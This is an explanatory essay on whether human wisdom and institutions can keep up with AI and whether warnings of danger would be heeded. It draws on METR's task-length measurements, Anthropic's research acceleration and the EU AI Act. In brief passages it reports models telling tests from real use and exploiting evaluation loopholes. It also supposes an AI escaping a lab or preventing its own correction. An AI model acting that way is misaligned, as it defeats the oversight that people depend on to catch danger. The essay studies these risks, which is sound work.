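# Whether human wisdom can keep pace with AI, and whether a warning of danger would be heard

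## What the argument says and what a warning has to achieve

People have long debated whether they and their institutions can learn to handle artificial intelligence (AI) as fast as companies are building it. Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable models of their time. Three of them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, openly aim to build systems that outdo people at most mental tasks, as Barnett and Scher noted in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be able to do the full range of intellectual work humans can do, and superintelligence would greatly exceed the best humans at nearly all of it.

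The first of two claims that run through the debate is that AI advances faster than the ability to govern it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it is deeply unclear whether its social and political systems are mature enough to use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries, notes that the best AI systems improve markedly from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Its writers began publishing updates between editions because a yearly survey was too slow, as they explained in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. "Wisdom gap" is the usual name for the claimed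 distance between what humanity can build and what it can judge, agree on and control. A related term, civilisational competence, means a society's ability to foresee a danger, agree on a response and carry it out in time.

The other claim is that monitoring AI systems closely could give warning in time. People seldom state this outright, but a good deal of policy depends on it. Amodei, for instance, wants limited rules for now. He thinks there is a decent chance that much stronger action will become right, but only if there is stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than he saw when he wrote. His position is sound only if that evidence arrives in time to act on it. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the evidence dilemma, because governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

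The first claim makes the second attractive, because an alarm is a substitute for foresight. A family that cannot predict which appliance will catch fire can still survive if it has a smoke detector and a clear exit, and leaves when the alarm sounds. Similarly, a society of limited wisdom might get by without foreseeing everything about AI, provided that it notices trouble and reacts. But noticing and reacting also take competence, so a society with a wide enough wisdom gap may fail at those too. A society can also act without an alarm. *Warning shots*, a 2026 essay, argues that concern about AI has spread for more than 15 years, and very fast since the start of 2026, without any catastrophe to drive it. It also argues that lost jobs could create the political will to stop AI before a disaster does.

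### Fire alarms, warning shots and thresholds

AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists six similar phrases used by writers on this subject, including "trigger event" and "Sputnik moment", and notes that their meanings differ and that writers use them inconsistently. Three ideas need to be kept separate.

In a 2017 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AGI would have no fire alarm, meaning a signal that makes it common knowledge that acting on a danger is now socially acceptable. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Without common knowledge, a group can fall into pluralistic ignorance, where each person privately worries but takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. A fire alarm frees people from the fear of looking foolish, even if it provides no new evidence of a fire. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*,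 on the explanatory site AISafety.info, gives the example of an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This would have been a fire alarm if people had already widely agreed that general human-level reasoning would follow soon after. AI systems have since reached gold-medal standard, as Bengio and colleagues record, but people had not widely agreed on this beforehand, so the result was not a fire alarm.

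A warning shot is a harmful or nearly harmful event that makes a larger future danger vivid to people who can act. Some writers use the phrase only for a global catastrophe, a definition that AI Impacts quotes. The wider sense includes near misses, such as an AI system trying to break out of a laboratory. A warning shot may frighten many people individually but fail as an alarm if each of them waits for somebody else to act.

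A capability threshold is a rule that fixes in advance the level of dangerous ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards or a halt. Developers publish their thresholds, and what follows when a model crosses one, in policies called frontier safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. To find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, developers mostly rely on evaluations, structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do.

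Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven research is an example of such a rule. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI automating that research rather than from more computing power or other inputs. In early November 2026 Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared the threshold with METR's findings and judged that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had. A rule fixed beforehand therefore leaves less room for argument, but it still leaves some, especially when it depends on an estimate.

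### The four links

Any of these can prevent harm only if a sign appears early enough, someone detects it, people with power accept it, and a response is ready and quick enough to matter.

The sign may not come at all. *What is a "warning shot"?*, also from AISafety.info, leaves open whether any warning shot will precede an existential disaster, meaning one that ends humanity or ruins its future for good. Whether a sign comes "early enough" also depends on how long the response takes. Two years' notice is enough for engineers to install a safeguard that takes six months, but not for governments to agree on a treaty that takes five years.

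Danger from an AI system can be hard to detect. People would probably lose control of the system gradually and then suddenly, without obvious warning signs, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026). Tests have also become less dependable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

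Acceptance can fail even when the harm is plain to everyone. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) considers a pandemic that somebody causes with AI's help. Nobody has settled where COVID-19 came from, and a pathogen designed with AI might carry no trace of its design. The company whose model the attacker used might hold the only record, or might have kept none, and would have reasons to stay quiet. Even if investigators trace the harm to AI, the public may respond by wanting more AI, for vaccines or for defence against the next cyberattack. The essay supports an immediate halt to frontier development and counts a warning as successful only if it turns people against that development. Someone who thinks better defences are the right answer would judge the same warning more successful. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?* points out that nobody can do a detailed failure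 analysis of what goes wrong inside an AI model, as engineers can with a crashed aircraft, which makes it harder to prove what an incident meant.

Finally, a warning has to produce a response. Political scientists use the term "policy window" for a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready solution and political will coincide. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* adds that the policy adopted in such a window tends to be whichever one is ready and looks easy. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a halt to frontier AI development, therefore propose building an "Off Switch" in advance, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop that development on demand. They argue that even people who see no need for a halt should want the ability to call one. But building it has drawbacks, which someone has to accept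 before the warning comes. Amodei worries that heavy government action can destroy economic value, coerce people who may turn out to be right, and backfire. One point of dispute is how much of that worry applies to preparing a response, as distinct from using it.

### What the chain is worth

A little arithmetic shows why four links are demanding. Write S for a timely sign, D for detection, A for acceptance and R for an adequate response. The chance that all four hold is

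P(S) × P(D given S) × P(A given S and D) × P(R given S, D and A).

Suppose that each of the four links holds with probability 0.7, independently of the others. Then the whole chain holds with probability 0.7⁴, or about 24%. The 0.7 is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure, but for any probability between 0 and 1 the chain is less likely to hold than a single link. For the chain to hold half the time, each link would have to hold about 84% of the time. If detection were perfect and the other three links stayed at 0.7, the chain would still hold only about 34% of the time, which is a reason for caution about plans that consist mainly of better monitoring.

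The links are probably not independent, and assuming they are could make the estimate too low or too high. A competent government might fund good testing, listen to the results and have a plan ready, while a careless one does none of this. Suppose the two kinds of government are equally likely, and each link holds with probability 0.9 under the competent one and 0.5 under the careless one. The average for each link is still 0.7, but the chain holds 36% of the time, which is the average of 66% under the competent government and 6% under the careless one. Other connections lower the total. Signs of danger tend to be faint and easy to dismiss at first, and to become undeniable only late. A severe pandemic would convince people that something had gone badly wrong, but, as *Warning shots for AI existential risk* observes, it might also leave governments too burdened to regulate while AI development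 carried on much as before. If we know only that each link holds 70% of the time, the whole chain could hold anywhere from never to 70% of the time.

Several warnings would help less than they would if they were independent, because they rely on the same institutions. With three fully independent warnings, each with a 24% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 56%. If the institutions are either ready to respond to all three or ready for none, that chance drops to 50%, and no number of further warnings can raise it above 70%. Detectors may also fail together. Bengio and colleagues note that separately developed models can share weaknesses because they seem to process information in similar ways, so three monitoring systems built on three companies' models could all miss the same danger.

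### Where AI stands in December 2026

How quickly people need to respond depends on how fast AI is advancing, and in December 2026 it is advancing fast but unevenly. METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a person would take. Its first study, in March 2025, found that this length was doubling about every seven months, and the more recent trend is closer to every four. An update in November 2026 added far longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in the update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Progress is strongest where a computer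 can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Models do worse on work that takes judgement. When METR had them design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work and concluded that they could not yet automate it, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief*. Benchmarks may also overstate AI's abilities. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at the same 80% success rate, task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times those OpenAI found in its internal work, and 41 times Google's. Yet AI is already speeding up its own development. METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution probably accounts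 for most of the gain, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders cannot fully check that estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

### The kinds of evidence

Measurements of how fast AI, governments and human judgement change help show whether there is a wisdom gap, although the three are rarely measured in the same units. The evidence on warnings is more scattered. Formal models can work out when a signal ought to change what a person or a government does, but their assumptions may not hold for real people. Experiments that put volunteers in a room filling with smoke can isolate why people sit still, but they observe strangers for minutes rather than ministries for years. Past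 disasters involved real institutions under pressure, but historians mostly study the warnings that left a record, and the technologies did not improve from month to month. Surveys and forecasts show what people expect would change their minds, which can differ from what does. The warning systems that companies and governments now run show which of the four links anyone has built. The events of 2026, including an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, come closest to a direct test because they concern AI itself and the people who would have to act on an alarm. However, there are few of them, and some of their consequences are still unfolding.

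## The argument that power grows faster than wisdom

The argument is about a century old and was first made about science rather than AI. In the 1920s the biologist J. B. S. Haldane and the philosopher Bertrand Russell disagreed about whether people could cope with the powers that science was giving them. Haldane thought morality would adapt by developing new ideals. Russell doubted that people could find enough "kindliness" to put those powers to good use, as The New Atlantis' *Daedalus and Icarus Revisited* recounts. In *The Scientific Outlook* (1931), Russell wrote that a scientific civilisation would be good only if wisdom grew along with knowledge.

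The atomic bomb made the condition urgent. In a 1949 lecture in *The Impact of Science on Society*, Russell described a race between "human skill as to means and human folly as to ends". He thought humanity had survived so far because it was too ignorant and incompetent to destroy itself, so growing competence removed a protection. He also explained why wisdom might not catch up by itself. Elders used to be worth listening to because the world they had learned about had changed little. Once conditions change within a lifetime, experience goes out of date as fast as people gain it.

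The astronomer Carl Sagan thought any technological species would face a race between its power and its wisdom. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), he wrote that some civilisations limit what they allow themselves to do and come safely through a "time of perils", while others perish. He said humans would "surely destroy" themselves if they went on gathering power without wisdom, and that to survive they would have to change both their institutions and themselves. He imagined that change taking many generations, a timescale that suits the settlement of other planets better than it suits AI.

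The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the idea to AI in *Superintelligence* (2014). He worried about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that years of progress take months or less. Faced with that prospect, he wrote, "we humans are like small children playing with a bomb". The passage, as given in Chace's review of the book, continues that a sensible child would put the bomb down, leave the room and fetch an adult. But Bostrom added that there are many children, each with a separate trigger, and no adult in sight. Most people being wise is therefore not enough, because the least careful child can set off the bomb for everyone. He also doubted that humans would keep the power. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* reports that he compared humans to gorillas, which are close relatives of humans and now live or die by human decisions.

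In *Life 3.0* (2017), Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, described a race between the power of technology and the wisdom to manage it. He argued that people had caught up by learning from their mistakes. They discovered fire, had many accidents, and then invented the fire extinguisher and the fire brigade. That method fails if the first serious accident with a technology leaves no chance to learn from it. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. He put the chance from AI, the largest contributor, at one in ten, and the chance from natural causes at about one in 10,000. These are one person's judgements, but if natural risks are anything like that small, nearly all the danger comes from what people have learned to do.

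Amodei opens his January 2026 essay with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact* and adds an explanation of why restraint is so hard. He describes a trap in which AI is so valuable that civilisation struggles to impose any limits on it. If one company holds back, others build the same thing nearly as fast, and if every democracy held back, authoritarian states would carry on. He called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", though he called for a slowdown later that year. His plan in January was to deny autocracies advanced chips for a few years, so that democracies could spend their lead on building AI more carefully. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, found these remedies more worth reading than the warnings. Quartz pointed out that Amodei issued the warning from a position built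 on venture capital. Anthropic would gain from a plan that keeps American companies ahead, which is a reason to check the plan closely. That interest doesn't make his description of the trap wrong, and few people are better placed to give it.

### The premises

None of these writers sets the argument out formally. Put together, their versions come to something like this:

1. AI will give people, or AI systems themselves, the power to do harm that nobody can undo.
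2. Developers and governments will not foresee the worst of that harm before they build the systems that cause it (a failure of foresight).
3. When the harm starts to show, institutions will not correct course before it becomes irreversible (a failure of speed).
4. Some of the people who control the power will misuse it even though they understand the danger (a failure of moral judgement).
5. Others will want to hold back but will press on, because they expect their rivals to (a failure of coordination).
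6. The abilities that would prevent these failures are growing more slowly than AI's power, and AI has outgrown them already or soon will.

The conclusion is that people face a serious chance of irreversible disaster unless they slow AI down or quickly become much better at handling it.

The argument doesn't depend on all four failures occurring at once. Poor foresight and slow institutions are mainly dangerous together, because a society can survive poor foresight if its institutions react fast enough, and slow institutions if it sees trouble coming decades ahead. But bad judgement or rivalry alone can ruin a society that knows exactly what is coming. American and Soviet leaders, for example, built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons even though they understood what the weapons could do.

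The failures also need different remedies. Better testing of AI models improves foresight, but it does little when two companies already know the danger and don't trust each other to stop. Faster legislation doesn't help if the legislators want the wrong thing. When someone says that humanity lacks the wisdom for AI, it is useful to ask which of the four failures they mean, because a proposal that addresses one may not address the others.

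The last premise contains two claims, and people often defend only the one about growth. Power can grow faster than wisdom for a long time without causing a shortage, provided wisdom started out ahead. Suppose institutions today could cope with a technology more demanding than current AI by some modest margin m. If AI's demands grow by d each year and the ability to meet them grows by a smaller amount a, the margin runs out after m / (d − a) years. A margin of 10, with demands growing by 3 a year and ability by 1, lasts five years. Nobody has a unit for any of these quantities, so the numbers are only an illustration. But the formula shows that a person can accept everything Russell wrote about the race and still disagree about how much of a head start is left. If some margin remains, wisdom only has to grow as fast as power to preserve it.

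### Why control tends to come late

Even capable and well-meaning people may fail to control a technology in time. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life people can change it easily, but they don't know what its effects will be. By the time they do know, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called Collingridge's dilemma. One of his examples was the car. A British royal commission in the early 1900s thought that the worst thing about cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time congestion and pollution became obvious, people had arranged their cities, jobs and homes around driving.

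AI models differ a lot in how quickly they reach the second stage. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can keep a copy and nobody can recall them all. Even a model that a company could withdraw gets harder to give up once hospitals, banks and the company's own engineers rely on it. Collingridge thought prediction would keep failing, so he advised people to prefer technologies whose mistakes are easy to notice and correct. By that standard, people can accept ignorance of AI's effects as normal, but they shouldn't build something nobody can switch off.

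Lawyers describe a related "pacing problem", in which technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it. Gary Marchant and colleagues published a book on it in 2011. Legislatures have little time, agencies have to consult the public and defend their rules in court, and a new statute describes technology as it was when the statute was drafted. In 1986, for example, the US Congress gave emails weaker protection from government searches once they had been on a server for more than 180 days. Storage was expensive then, and leaving a message on a server for that long looked like abandoning it. People later kept years of email online, but the rule remained law for decades.

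The pacing problem would exist even if everyone learned a technology's effects on the first day, because institutions would still act slowly. The problem is limited, though, since laws against fraud and negligence already apply to new machines, and a slow legislature sometimes avoids regulating a danger that never arrives. The delay matters most where officials need a power that no general law gives them, such as the power to inspect a model before its developer releases it.

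### A century in a decade

Collingridge was thinking of technologies that took decades to spread. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider what happens if AI compresses a century of technological progress into ten years. They imagine that everything from 1925 to 2025 had happened in the decade after 1925. About 200 days would have separated the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed the negotiators would have taken a far riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

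Better tools don't make people think, learn or negotiate ten times faster, and terms of office stay the same length. If thought and politics did speed up as much as technology, the same history would happen in less time. Because they don't, MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a second picture, in which technology advances at its usual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. This extends the pacing problem to all human decisions, including those of voters and generals.

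MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such a speed-up because human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while AI's could grow about 25-fold. Models get roughly ten times cheaper to run each year, and the computing power available to run them grows about two and a half times. This makes little difference while AI does only a small share of research. But if human and AI effort were equal at the start of a year, the total would be about 13 times larger by the end of it. They argue that progress would be very fast even if AI never improved itself and computing power soon stopped growing, as long as AI can substitute for human researchers.

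But more research effort doesn't bring proportionally more discoveries. Researchers duplicate each other's work, the easy ideas run out, and experiments take time. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) examine these frictions for research on AI itself in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They use a quantity, r, that measures the gains from extra research effort relative to the rate at which further gains get harder to find. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below. They cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If AI did all the research, r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed the work, progress would be ten times faster within about 18 months. They find mixed evidence on whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would slow this down. Even if AI's abilities rose very fast, not every other field would keep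 up. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect mathematics to speed up much more than drug development, which has to wait for slow experiments.

Uneven progress may be more dangerous than progress that is fast everywhere. AI could help design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, as Chan and colleagues point out, but a virus spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to one patient at a time. In computer security, attack and defence might both move at the speed of AI. A society could therefore keep up with one danger while falling badly behind on another.

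MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that people could sensibly leave some hard decisions to a superintelligence that reliably does what they want, but other problems will arrive before it does. Somebody could use AI well short of superintelligence to seize a country, and would then own the systems that came later. Treaties and elections also take time, however intelligent the AI is. Some agreements are possible only before superintelligence arrives. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power to a 20% chance of all of it, and so agree in advance to share whatever the winner gains, but once one of them had won, it would have no reason to sign.

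### The case that people are already failing

The argument so far concerns what could go wrong at high speed. Writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue more directly that people are handling the problem badly now. *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, discusses why societies leave solvable problems unsolved. Sometimes the person who decides gains nothing from deciding well, or the people who know the answer can't convince those who could act on it. In other cases, everyone would be better off under a different arrangement, but nobody can move to it alone. One of his examples is babies who can't absorb food. For years American hospitals fed them through a drip based on soybean oil, which damaged their livers, although doctors in Europe were already using a product made from fish oil.

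In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI is in a worse state than medicine. They compare it to alchemy because developers grow models through training without understanding what they have made, and offer hopes where a mature engineering field would offer calculations. Engineers understand space probes and nuclear reactors far better, yet some of those machines still fail. A team building superintelligence would have to succeed on its first attempt at a system powerful enough to cause a disaster, because such a system could prevent anyone from correcting it.

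Other writers add evidence about institutions. Ord noted in *The Precipice* that the body overseeing the international ban on biological weapons had a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. Aguirre (2025) observes in *Keep the Future Human* that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a statement that advanced AI poses a risk of extinction, and their companies then went on building it.

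The signatures are good evidence of a failure to coordinate but not of a lack of foresight, because the signers had seen the danger. Yudkowsky's cases show that institutions can fail even when the answer is known, but he picked them because they were failures. A fair test would also count the treatments that hospitals adopted promptly. The alchemy comparison is the most important part of the case and the most disputed. Amodei agrees that making an AI model is more like growing something than building it. But he doesn't accept that theory alone can show disaster to be inevitable, or even probable, because he thinks neat theories about how AI must behave have often turned out wrong. That is a fair reply to someone who is certain of disaster, but it is less useful to a developer who wants to promise safety, because a developer who can't predict what a system will do can't rule out bad outcomes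 either.

### Objections and replies

Russell conceded in *Knowledge and Wisdom* that although most people would agree that wisdom hasn't kept up with knowledge, they disagree about how to define it. His own definition includes a sense of proportion, a good choice of ends, and escape from "the tyranny of the here and now". He thought medical research had lacked proportion when it cut infant deaths in Asia and Africa without regard for the food supply, and had lowered living standards there as a result. Asia's food production went on to grow faster than its population, so Russell misjudged his own example. Dividing wisdom into four abilities answers much of the objection that it is too vague, because researchers can score forecasts, time the passage of laws and check whether rivals keep their agreements. Moral judgement has no comparable test, and a version of the argument that depends on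 people being wicked or foolish is the hardest to check.

Another complaint is that the same reasoning would have condemned earlier technologies. Russell wrote that whether the near future would be much better or much worse than the past would be "decided within the next few years". He also thought that a scientific society could not be stable without a world government holding a monopoly of armed force. No such government exists, yet civilisation has survived the 77 years since his lecture. This is evidence against his timetable, but weaker evidence against the danger. If the risk of a civilisation-ending war had been 1% a year, the chance of surviving 77 years would have been about 46%, so survival would not be surprising. At 5% a year the chance would have been only about 2%, so risks that high now look unlikely. A steady 1% a year would still be intolerable, because it adds up to about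 63% over a century. The argument never applied to railways, electricity and vaccines, because people could survive their mistakes with them and learn from them.

Societies normally become wiser by trial and error, and this works for many of AI's harms. When a chatbot gives bad medical advice, the developer can find the fault and retrain the model. But trial and error works only if people survive the mistakes and the small mistakes resemble the large ones. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the small mistakes are not enough of a guide, because people can learn little from a system too weak to escape human control about how a stronger one would behave. The philosopher Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, separates unsolved problems that people can reasonably expect to solve from those they can't, and puts a hostile superintelligence in the first group. Nobody has yet controlled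 a superintelligence, so Agar can't appeal to a record of success with the problem itself. His expectation would be well founded if success with weaker systems carried over to stronger ones, but Yudkowsky and Soares dispute that it does.

AI could also help people make wiser decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope for AI systems that check claims, forecast events and advise governments. They cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted a couple of months. Aguirre shares this hope and proposes building powerful AI tools that stay under human control, using them to improve institutions, and building anything superhuman and autonomous only after people know how to do it safely and can govern it. But people would need good advice before the danger arises, and tests of AI judgement so far give mixed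 results. AI can also use the same persuasive skill to spread false beliefs. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that leaders may not listen to good advice, since they already choose advisers partly for loyalty when impartial experts are available. Better advice also doesn't by itself end a rivalry, although AI might help rivals check that each is keeping its promises.

Delaying AI would also cause deaths if AI would cure diseases. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of about 8.2 billion. On the most generous assumption, advanced AI would end all death on the day it arrived. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would then save more lives on average than it lost if it cut the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the threshold falls to about 0.07 points, and counting future generations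 lowers it much further. So even a large number of deaths from delay doesn't rule it out. But the calculation is no reason to think that a year's delay would reduce the risk at all. If companies spent the year idle, or less careful ones used it to catch up, the delay would cause deaths without making AI safer. The case for waiting therefore depends on a plan for using the time.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI's effects will unfold over decades rather than as a sudden shock, so societies will have time to adapt. They separate the invention of AI methods from the building of products and from their adoption, and argue that adoption is limited by how fast people and organisations can change. Factories took about 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings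 and ways of working around it. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. They prefer to make society more resilient to shocks, and they distrust attempts to restrict who may have powerful AI, which could concentrate power in a few hands.

Slow adoption is well documented, but it protects people only from harms that depend on widespread adoption. Writing about jobs, Amodei replies that it "merely" buys time, and not necessarily much, because startups will help slow companies use AI or put them out of business. AI research is a clearer exception, because the developers of the best models use them first inside their own companies and don't have to wait for hospitals or ministries to change. A terrorist group doesn't need the rest of the economy to adopt AI either. The benefits of AI depend largely on how fast most organisations change, but some of the worst harms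 depend on the fastest or least careful one. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that an attacker still faces many obstacles in the physical world, and that defenders will have AI too. Chan and colleagues accept part of this, saying that even superhuman systems might not speed up technology much if experiments, supply chains and regulation still take time. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to expect time to adapt in employment and public services, but a much weaker one for AI research inside the companies or for attacks by small groups.

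## Measurements of how fast AI, governments and judgement move

How long institutions have to adapt depends partly on how fast AI improves. The most widely quoted measure of this improvement is METR's "time horizon", the length of the tasks a model can complete.

### Task length

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task several times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the next step is to fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the task's length. The curve can be written as

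P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds half the time when t equals h, so h is its 50% time horizon. If β were 1, the same model would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks a quarter as long. METR plots h on a logarithmic scale against each model's release date, and the slope of a straight line through the points gives the doubling time.

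The time horizon describes how hard tasks are, and models usually finish them several times faster than people do. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks near that length and always failed on another third, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task.

METR originally estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubled every seven months, based on models from 2019 to 2025. By October 2026, its estimate of the doubling time for the period after 2023 was about 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. After the November update, Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gave the doubling time as roughly 3.6 months and said the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

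The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. In January, METR (2026) said it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February, the interval around the time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Understanding AI reported that METR's David Rein called such estimates very noisy. The tasks added in November were meant to help with this. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. An error that affects every task equally raises or lowers the whole trend line without changing its slope. The slope could be wrong if METR gave its harder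 tasks to more skilled people, which the reanalysis could not test.

Even if the doubling time of AI time horizons is reliable, each doubling isn't an equal gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

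Time horizons are shorter on real work than on benchmarks. Naam compares two horizons at 80% success, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. The one extrapolated from benchmarks for 1 September is 26.7 hours, while the one for real work at OpenAI is 133 times shorter, or about 12 minutes. Some of the tasks people give agents may be impossible for anyone, which would lower the 80% horizon however capable the model was. But a gap that large is a good reason not to assume that a model that can complete week-long METR tasks can also do a week of office work.

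Task length also doesn't measure danger. A short answer that solves the one step a would-be poisoner couldn't manage is more dangerous than a week of competent work on a payroll system.

### Acceleration at Anthropic

METR used a different measure to estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The published part of the estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. METR estimated that the index has grown 1.9 times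 as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other developers' models lowered the ratio to 1.4. METR said this lower figure may have arisen because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration is tentative, and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides some support from outside Anthropic. It tested which curves best predicted data they had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. However, it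 attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which is a different cause from AI doing the research.

If METR is right, AI must be making Anthropic's researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra explains that a model's ability depends on both computing power and better software. If each used to supply half of the growth, and computing power keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Researchers also need computing power to run experiments. In a simple model where experiments and labour matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate of software progress would take nine times as much labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times at first, and perhaps ten now that the easier ideas have gone. Anthropic staff informally put their speed-up at about 12 times, but people are poor judges of this. In a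 trial METR published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

### How long a law takes

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The Commission's powers to enforce it against developers of general-purpose models began 64 months later, in August 2026. It can now evaluate those models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The number of doublings of task length in those 64 months depends heavily on the doubling time.

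| Assumed doubling time | Doublings in 64 months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months throughout | 9.1 | about 570-fold |
| 7 months until the end of 2023, then 129 days | 12.0 | about 4,200-fold |
| 3.6 months throughout | 17.8 | about 220,000-fold |

The middle row is the most realistic, since AI was not advancing at its 2026 pace in 2021. Even so, 12 doublings overstate how out of date the law was, because legislators rewrote it before passing it. The 2021 proposal had almost nothing on general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and negotiators had agreed on rules for such models by December 2023. About 13 months is fast for a body that has to satisfy 27 governments and a parliament.

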